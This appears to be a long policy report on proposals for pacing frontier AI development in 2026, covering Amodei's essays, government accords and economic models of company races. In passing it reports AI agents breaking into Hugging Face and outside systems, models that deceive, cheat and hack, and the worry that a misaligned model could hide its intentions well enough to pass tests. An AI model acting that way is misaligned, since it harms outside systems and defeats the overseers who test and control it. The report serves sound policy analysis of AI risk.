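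### What Amodei wants to slow

Amodei changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe.

He thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Models at the time could not deceive people, cheat or hack to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned almost nothing from them about those dangers. Current models do all three, and researchers can study how. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment.

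His plan has three steps:

| Step | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models |
| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
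| Global coordination | Democracies and authoritarian governments | Agreements whose compliance each side can verify |

Only the step with evaluators is a commitment, and only Anthropic made it. The other steps are requests to everyone else, as Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, though, they have no legal powers and are there by invitation, to check and report.

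The step that would limit speed requires other companies to cooperate. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. He did not say in September how fast would be too fast, or what the evaluators would measure to decide this.

### Four ways to slow development

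A week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, tried to answer those questions. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* describes four methods that the American government could impose on developers, with outside auditors working in each company to enforce them.

| Method | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | People can still make models more efficient and store up data for later |
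| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | It gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak |
| Age limit on AI researchers | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| Maximum risk | Assessors must put each company's risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month | It relies on judgement, which companies or governments could bend |

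If danger seemed close, the group would begin with a pause. It would then use either the computing shares or the age limit, and set a maximum risk once competent assessors existed.

Under the computing shares, a company would have 5% of its chips left for making its models more capable. A company now using half its chips for this would have to cut the work by 90%. Because safety research would have to be public, the auditors would not need to decide whether each project was really about safety. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would fund the work alone and share the results with all its rivals.

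The age limit has little effect if each new model is only slightly better at research than the last, but it slows research a great deal if new models are much better, which is when a slowdown would be most useful. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly therefore have less reason to object to the limit.

The AI Futures Project prefers the limit on risk in principle, because it rewards a company for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. A company could, for example, choose a less efficient design that is easier for people to monitor. In the group's illustrative figures, rushing through the most dangerous period carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit could cut this only to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The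 group notes that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

It also warns that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic makes that danger easy to imagine. Computing shares are harder to abuse in this way, since they apply equally to everyone and an auditor can count chips.

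The forecasters would begin aggressive pacing when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then, but all of them want to try mild pacing now, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for published safety research.

### How long would the American lead last?

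Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the American lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at about four to eight months. But the project thinks Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped completely, because there would be less to copy. Much of Chinese developers' progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

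The table shows how long a six-month lead would last. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers took a year to catch up, the Chinese developers would be moving at half their normal speed. The table assumes that they would move at three-quarters of their normal speed if the Americans slowed to half of theirs.

| American developers | Chinese speed does not change | Chinese speed falls too |
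|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 months | 12 months |
| Slow to half speed | 12 months | 24 months |

In the bottom right-hand case, American developers give up a year of progress before China catches up, twice as much as Amodei's rule allows. The one-year estimate is the weak point, because nobody has seen how Chinese laboratories perform without new American models to learn from.

The Chinese models of autumn 2026 are broadly consistent with an American lead of some months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, was the best model that anyone could download. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported Alibaba's claim that its new Qwen4-Max rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but the top three models in Artificial Analysis' ranking that month were all American.

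The Epoch Capabilities Index is more useful than rankings for measuring the size of the lead, because rankings cannot distinguish four months from eight. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into this one score, and found in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a lead of four to eight months would equal about five to nine points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November, so if the estimate is right, the best Chinese model should have scored between 165 and 169.

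Even this conversion is rough, because a lead in months is a poor measure when progress comes in jumps. A model that scored 169 in November would be about four months behind on the usual trend. But it would be only about two months behind by the calendar, because the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had exactly that score and was released in early September.

Comparisons of released models also leave out the models that each country's laboratories use only internally. Vonk was struck by how far ahead Anthropic's internal models seemed to be of those it sold. If Chinese laboratories release their best models sooner than American ones do, the American lead is longer than these comparisons show.

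Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage lies in having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that counting months is the wrong approach. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so it could make up lost time quickly. He considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American developers shared their country's chips equally, each would have only 1.8 times as many as a single Chinese project. His argument also depends on export controls keeping advanced chips out of China.

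The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined state. China might therefore steal a superhuman model that a company rushes to build. If developers slowed down and spent the time on security, their lead over China might grow.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but he asks what a lead in AI would give a country. Military domination also requires factories, energy, engineers and allies, so a slightly better model is not enough to produce it. If AI became so powerful that none of those mattered, he sees no reason to assume that the American government would still control it. This is a good objection to treating every month of the lead as precious, but it is weaker in cybersecurity, where even a short head start can let one side repair its software or break into another's.

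### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued on September 12 that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition.

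In response to the point about China, Amodei has proposed slowing down only as much as the American lead allows, and has asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which would lengthen that lead. He also wants the United States to talk to China about safety, and has praised the White House for its steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. If every developer slowed by the same amount, they would stay in the same order, and Anthropic was at or near the front. It could also afford outside evaluators more easily than a new competitor. Karpf notes that ahead of its share sale, Anthropic was also describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

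But the details of Amodei's proposals don't fit the charge well. In a second essay, published on November 30, he asks that federal rules set a minimum that states may exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for one national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

Sacks's dare is also a poor test of sincerity, because a company can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. A company that slows down alone gives much better evidence of its sincerity.

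Karpf instead objects to the idea that AI companies should police themselves at all. On this view, Amodei could be sincere and still be the wrong person to decide how fast his own company should go. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants legislation, but the first official response was an agreement under which the companies would keep policing themselves.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

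On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies building frontier models should have:

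1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and afterwards. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical dangers, and should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
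4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is not law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, but the signers left open the possibility of turning its measures into regulations later.

An outside auditor and a board committee could still help. For example, they might have found out within months whether OpenAI's superalignment team was getting the computing power the company had promised. The committee would be weaker at a company whose chief executive controls most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

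The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could satisfy all four layers while building more capable models as fast as it could, provided its controls kept up. The accord's outside auditor also has a narrower task than the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, who would have continuous access and check whether companies kept their promises about pace.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. That same day, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

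Trump also ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers everything from a spam filter to a machine far beyond human ability, so any future American rule on only such machines will need another name for them.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's report that month. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the accord. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call, and no Chinese developer signed the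 accord.

Neither document therefore contains the rule that Altman, Amodei and Pachocki had asked for, and neither penalises a company that speeds up while the others hold back. Shared alerts would help a company learn of dangers its rivals had found, and audits could make it more confident that they were being careful. That might be enough in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to hold back if it expects the others to do the same.

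### Did releases slow down?

The companies' announcements showed no sign of a slowdown. The table lists some of the most capable American models released after the summer.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, for selected organisations at first |
| October 28 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
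| By November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 18 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon |

Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis said the company was accelerating its releases. OpenAI released the successor to GPT-6 Astra within 11 weeks. Hassabis and Altman had both endorsed a slower pace between these releases.

Capability also rose quickly, which frequent releases alone would not show. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose five points, from 169 for GPT-6 Astra to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released 67 days later. At 14 points a year, it would have risen by less than three. Epoch AI reported on November 17 that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly matched Fable 5.2, so the jump was not limited to one company.

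This is good evidence that the frontier did not slow down in the two months after September 12. It is much weaker evidence that it sped up, because records come in jumps and a single good model can put the index ahead of its trend for a while. We also can't learn much from these models about whether the companies kept their word, because frontier models take months to build and developers had probably begun work on all of these before their leaders endorsed a slowdown.

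### Money and computing power

Companies that expected to slow down for long might raise less money and buy fewer chips. In September OpenAI did put off selling shares to the public. Altman told *Fortune* that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Basu reports that he wanted to wait until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private could remove some pressure to keep going, since a listed company has to explain a costly pause to shareholders every quarter.

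Although OpenAI had postponed a listing, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the same month, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay that price also expect a return, even if they are fewer and more patient than public shareholders.

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in the autumn. In its prospectus, it described how it could come to be worth more than $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

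This fundraising doesn't prove bad faith. A developer needs chips to serve customers and to study safety, and under the AI Futures Project's computing shares it could keep buying as many as it liked. The important thing is how the company uses them. If it moved half its chips from training to serving customers, its models would improve much more slowly, but its total spending would stay the same.

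### Development behind closed doors

Release dates can make a company's development look slower or faster than it is. Suppose company A finishes a model in September and lets its own researchers use it at once, but doesn't sell it until December. It would look cautious even though its research had not slowed. If company B stopped all training in September but then released a model it had already finished, it would look as though it were still racing.

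Recursive self-improvement makes A's case the more worrying one. A company that keeps its best model private protects the public from misuse but can still use that model to build the next one. Limiting who could use Mythos Preview and Astra did not by itself slow research.

The limited evidence about the pace of development since September is mixed. OpenAI carried out an emergency pause that month, METR estimated that Anthropic had sped up, and Google DeepMind gave two differing accounts of its own progress. An outsider cannot combine these into a single measure of pace, and only METR's estimate came from outside the company concerned.

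Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators since Amodei's first essay. They could in principle compare chip use from month to month and see which models were helping with research, but the public would still learn only what Anthropic allowed the evaluators to publish.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

In his second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He again ruled out a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

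The speed limit is a version of the AI Futures Project's age limit. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and the AI Futures Project had suggested nine months (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026). The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

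A 14-day wait sets a company back by less than 14 days of research, because its researchers keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one does, the company loses 14 × (1 − 1/*r*) days. It would lose seven days if the new model doubled the speed of research, and less than three if the model raised the speed by a quarter. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 45 days if research speed doubled.

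Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. On what he considers an optimistic assumption, that dangerous capability is still six generations of Claude away, the six waits would total 84 days, and even less research time would be lost.

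Apart from the delay itself, the wait might be useful because it gives Anthropic two weeks to test a model before it can influence its successors, which is when a misaligned model could start to do lasting damage. But Pachocki warns that it is getting harder to tell how a model reasons, and a model that hid its intentions well enough might easily pass two weeks of tests.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed its next model. The company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike a postponed release, this delays development. At the usual rate of progress, six weeks is worth one to two points on Epoch's index, and a delay of that length would use up between a sixth and a third of a four-to-eight-month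 lead over China.

The delay is the best evidence so far that a company acted on September's promises. GPT-6.2 Astra had just drawn level with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic had no clear lead over OpenAI to give up, and under the simple rule it should not have slowed down. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning of trading is weak evidence of how investors would react if OpenAI or Google then pulled ahead.

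Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but not the strategy behind it. Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that rivals will copy its safety practices, and he argues that they copy the racing as well. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set a good example.

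If that is right, Anthropic could delay for much longer than six weeks without losing its influence. Its evaluators could also find out what the current delay has achieved by checking whether the chips reserved for pretraining went to safety work or to other research on making Claude more capable.

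## December 2025 to November 2026: economic models of when rivals slow down

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, though no law required it to. Between December 2025 and November 2026, several economists asked whether rivals would ever slow down by much more than that on their own. Their answers differ mainly because their models assume different things about how much a company gains by finishing first and how soon it can react when a rival speeds up.

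### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race may not slow down even if the possible disaster becomes much worse. His model, which he first circulated in December 2025, has two rivals (companies or countries) that can each launch AGI at any time.

A launch costs *I*. With probability π the AGI works as intended, and whoever launched it gets its full value, *V*, while the rival gets nothing. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and each side loses *D*. Suppose π is 80%, *I* is 8, *D* is 100 and *V* is 20.

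| Average result for A | A launches first | B launches first |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a working AGI | 16 | 0 |
| Share of the disaster | −20 | −20 |
| Cost of launching | −8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−12** | **−20** |

A expects to lose by launching, but to lose more if B launches, so A launches first. The disaster harms A equally whichever of them launches, so it drops out of the comparison. Launching first is better for A than being second when *V* exceeds *I*/π, which is 10. A expects to gain from launching only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which is 35. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". If the disaster becomes twice as bad, the lower value stays at 10 and the upper one rises to 60, so the region grows and neither side becomes more cautious.

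A developer that is confident in its own safety work has more reason to hurry. If A thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of working and B's has only a 75% chance, A gains an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. A will then launch once *V* exceeds 3.75 instead of 10. If *D* is 200, A would launch even a worthless AGI, just to keep B from launching. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google.

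The weak point is that the table omits the case in which neither side launches and both get 0. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will launch if A waits. A then loses an average of 20*q* by waiting, against 12 by launching, so A should wait if *q* is below 60%. If *D* is 200, A should wait if *q* is below 80%. A worse disaster therefore does make A more willing to wait if A thinks B might wait too.

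Tan defends the assumption by saying he is describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to race at all. In that model, restraint can last if the harm from a disaster is larger than the advantage of being first.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the rewards unchanged. He proposes changing the rewards by having developers post a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they launched without an independent safety certificate, or by having the winner share the prize. In his example, the deposit would have to be 200, twice one side's loss in a disaster, to prevent a launch until it benefited the two sides combined. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit on that scale if the disaster were the end of the world. If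 the winner shared the prize instead, the loser would have to get about 42% of the AGI's value, roughly four times the share that the 2019 windfall clause gave away in its main example.

### A race against a moving safety line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia published in September 2026, replaces the single launch with a continuous choice of speed. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment in response to the other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

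A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Each company's profits therefore grow at α − β if both race, and at *g* times that rate if both keep to the safety line.

Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both companies race, *g* is 0.5, the companies discount future profits at *r* = 0.15 a year, and the hazard is the same at every distance above the line. A steadily growing stream of profits is worth this year's profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate, and a hazard works like an addition to the discount rate.

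- Pacing together is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times this year's profit.
- Racing together is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *h*) times this year's profit, where *h* is the hazard.

The two are equal when *h* is 0.05, roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. This comparison shows what the companies would prefer if they could choose together. To work out what they will do when each chooses alone, Fudenberg and Koh derive two limits on *h*. The lower limit, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is also 0.05 here. When *h* is below it, pacing cannot last, because either company does better by racing whatever its rival does. The upper limit, (1 − *g*)α, depends on how much a company gains from its own progress, so it cannot be calculated from the 10% figure alone. If α is 0.14 and β is 0.04, the upper limit is 0.07.

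| Hazard above the safety line | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing |
| From 0.05 to 0.07 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each company expects of the other |
| Above 0.07 | Pacing |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.06, pacing is worth 10 and racing 9.1, yet a company that expects its rival to race forever will race too, because slowing down would give up its position for only a short period of safety. Above 0.07, that short period is valuable enough that a leader would slow down even if its rival never did.

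In the model, the danger depends only on the more capable company, so a company that is behind cannot make anyone safer by slowing down. When the two companies pace, the leader waits at the safety line until the other catches up, and then they advance together. The threat that both will race if either breaks away can also keep them pacing.

The table assumes that the companies start on the safety line. If they have already passed it, they have to stop until safety research catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 0.06, two evenly matched companies would wait if catching up took less than about 11 months, and would race if it took longer. At 0.10, they would wait up to a little over three years. Pacing is therefore easier to start before capability is far ahead of safety.

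Greater danger helps in this model because a company can avoid it by persuading its rival to stay on the line. In Tan's model, a company's loss from the disaster is the same whatever it does, so greater danger doesn't change when the rivals launch.

### Secret progress

A company could also race in secret, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which outsiders see a company's AI model only some time after the company has built it. A company that cheats can race undetected during that lag, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival can't close. A longer lag gives companies more incentive to cheat.

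With the same growth rates, pacing would survive a lag of up to about six months at a hazard of 0.051, about a year at 0.052, and six and a half years at 0.06. Above 0.07, it would survive any lag. A few months of secrecy would therefore hardly matter at 0.06, and secrecy is most harmful when the hazard is barely high enough to justify slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from outside evaluators who track their internal progress. Their conclusion is the best theoretical support so far for Amodei's embedded evaluators, as long as rivals learn what the evaluators find. But Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model that a hidden system poses no danger until its maker releases it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so this assumption understates the danger of developing AI in secret.

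### Three companies with numbers attached

Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate where the real companies fall. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts numbers on a race among three companies. He models what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

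Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the company chooses how much goes to capability. Danger comes from running a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
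|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the research share that is best for the three companies together. It is almost a halt, and the large fall in risk depends on a delay of more than four years. The last row shows the result if a government would accept only a year's delay because it fears China would catch up. The chance of catastrophe is then still nearly one in two.

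### Why halving research buys only four months

The delays are long because a company has to cut research drastically to slow down much. If *x* is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research and *T* is the length of the takeoff period in months, Gan's formula with his numbers is:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)

At 50%, the square root is 1 and *T* is 18. If the company halves its research share to 25%, the square root is 1.41, the right-hand side is 3.59, and *T* is 22.1, so the company arrives only about four months later.

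Extra chips have diminishing returns in the model, so a company with half as many still works at 71% of its former speed. On its own, that would make 18 months of work take about 25. But computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, which shortens the delay by more than three months.

If a rule left 5% of computing power for capability research, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the takeoff period would last about 33 months. Cutting capability research by a quarter would delay the end of takeoff by less than two months.

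### What makes the companies race

Gan asks how much another month of delay must improve safety before a company will accept the delay. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's danger. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule, the industry accepts another month if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0025, which makes up for receiving profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much.

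Most of the difference comes from a commercial prize that goes to one winner. If the three companies are evenly matched, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it, but a company a year ahead of the other two has a 55% chance. The rest of the difference arises because each company ignores the two-thirds of the loss its research could cause that would fall on the other two.

The two causes reinforce each other. Without the prize, the companies would devote only 0.33% of their computing power to capability research, and the risk would fall to 12%. If the prize remained but each company took full account of the danger from its own research, they would devote 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. The prize explains about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. This figure is an average over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

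### One careful company, more rivals and open research

If only one company adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only partly, cutting their shares from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as a common rule would bring. By Gan's formulas, the careful company finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

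A milder slowdown reduces a company's chance of winning by much less. A company that fell six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals, the length of Anthropic's delay, would still have a 31% chance of winning. Its rivals might not slow down in response, though. With the prize that Gan assumes, they would barely react to a small slowdown, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and they make it faster in Gan's. In Gan's model, two companies would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk. Four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. These figures assume that the number of companies does not affect the industry's total risk at a given research share. If each new company instead adds its own risk, research shares can fall as companies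 join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the whole industry. The companies would then choose to slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. His model also includes only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out what criminals or terrorists could do with the published findings.

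### More safety work and the White House Accord

In another version, every company must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The risk falls from 75.0% to 53.6%, but the companies also race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power and leaving nothing for customers. The same safety requirement would reduce the risk to 4.1% if it were combined with a common rule on research.

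No real company would stop serving its customers for the whole period, since those customers pay for its chips. The companies in Gan's model can because it leaves out income from sales. Han's earlier game, in which regular income made caution easier in a long race, suggests that real companies would be slower to give up everything else for the prize.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord. He concludes that its audits might increase or improve safety work but will not slow the race, even if they become compulsory. This conclusion follows from his model's assumption that only the research share determines a company's speed, since the accord does not change that share.

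In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits that revealed secret progress to rivals could also help companies trust one another enough to slow down. But the accord does not require auditors to publish their results, so it may not provide this benefit either.

### Six ways to write a pacing rule

In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares possible rules, assuming that companies obey them. The paper starts from the same 18-month takeoff period with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan adjusts each rule to delay some stage of development by a year, except the safety minimum, which causes no delay.

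| Rule | What it does | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Computing shares | Gives 25% of computing power to safety, about 67% to customers and the rest to capability | 58.6 |
| Pause with safety work | Stops capability research for a year and moves its chips to safety | 54.8 |
| Safety minimum | Moves chips from customers to safety and leaves capability research alone | 29.1 |
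| Pause for customers | Stops both kinds of research for a year and gives all the chips to customers | 12.3 |
| Risk ceiling | Slows a company whenever its monthly danger would pass a fixed level | 10.5 |
| Age limit | Makes companies do capability research with an older model | 6.8 |

The best two rules move a large share of computing power into safety research early, when new knowledge can still prevent much of the danger. The ceiling and the age limit slow development mostly near the end, when each month of delay adds another month with a very dangerous model.

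This counts against Amodei's proposed speed limit of 60 to 90 days, which is a form of age limit. In Gan's scenario, even an age limit of 21 months lowers risk by less than seven points. But Gan's rule only slows research, while Amodei's wait would also leave time for testing.

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests, because it depends on how much protection safety research provides. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3% of all later danger, a figure nobody has measured. He also tried nine other sets of assumptions. In every case, the computing shares lowered the risk, by 15 to 71 points, and so did the pause with safety work, by 21 to 68. The ceiling lowered the risk by as much as 74 points in one case and raised it by as much as 24 in another.

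A rule that slows companies down can raise the risk if safety research achieves little, because people live with dangerous models for longer and gain no protection. If safety research achieved nothing, the computing shares would add 5.4 points to the risk and the age limit would add 16.8.

### Promising both safety and speed

The same uncertainty affects a government that wants to promise both a ceiling on monthly danger and a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. A company that used all its chips for safety research would need at least 17.2 months to bring the danger down to the ceiling.

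The takeoff period could last at most 30 months, so no rule could keep both promises if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. The actual threshold could be higher, because this calculation assumes the company never has to use chips for development during that period.

Gan does find a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times what he assumes. The company spends a year entirely on safety research and then follows its original schedule a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so staying on that schedule takes an eighth of them instead of half, and the company can keep using the rest for safety research. At that minimum productivity, the risk is 8%.

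But customers would get nothing for 30 months. Safe Superintelligence already works without customers, while OpenAI or Anthropic would lose most of its income.

### What the numbers assume

The 18 months and the 75% are Gan's starting assumptions, which he doesn't present as forecasts. He took both, and the number of companies, from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He then set the effect of a head start on the chance of winning so that racing companies would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't show that companies will race this fast, only how strong their reasons would have to be if they did.

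The results also depend heavily on the assumed size of the prize. Gan assumes that the prize is half the industry's total value, or three times what each company would be worth without it. If the prize were only as large as that basic value, and a head start helped as much as before, racing companies would spend 8.4% on capability research and the risk would be 49%. That is almost as good as the result of a common rule that adds a year. It supports the idea behind the windfall clause and Tan's proposal that the winner should share the prize.

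Many people would consider a 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race far too high. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than his, but perhaps not by that much. He therefore repeated the calculation with a 25% chance.

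| | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Capability research under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Share of the gap in risk that the prize explains | 65% | 44% |

A common rule then removes 21 points of risk instead of 69, and still delays the end of the takeoff period by about two and a half years. Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on what people would lose by waiting for better medicine and other benefits, a loss the model does not include. The prize also matters less, and ignoring the harm to rivals becomes the larger cause of the race.

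If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the companies would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a prize. Earlier profits are reason enough, because each company bears only a third of a fairly small danger. Fudenberg and Koh also find that low danger leads to racing, but in their model the threshold depends on how fast safety research advances.

### Can companies slow down without a binding rule?

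In Tan's and Gan's models, rivals mostly cannot slow down, while in Fudenberg and Koh's they sometimes can. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies can respond to one another. In Gan's main model, each company chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. A company that pledges to use the share set by the common rule gains by breaking the pledge, and its rivals never react. Rivals in Tan's model cannot react either, because the first launch ends the game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and can start racing as soon as one cheats, so cheating gains much less.

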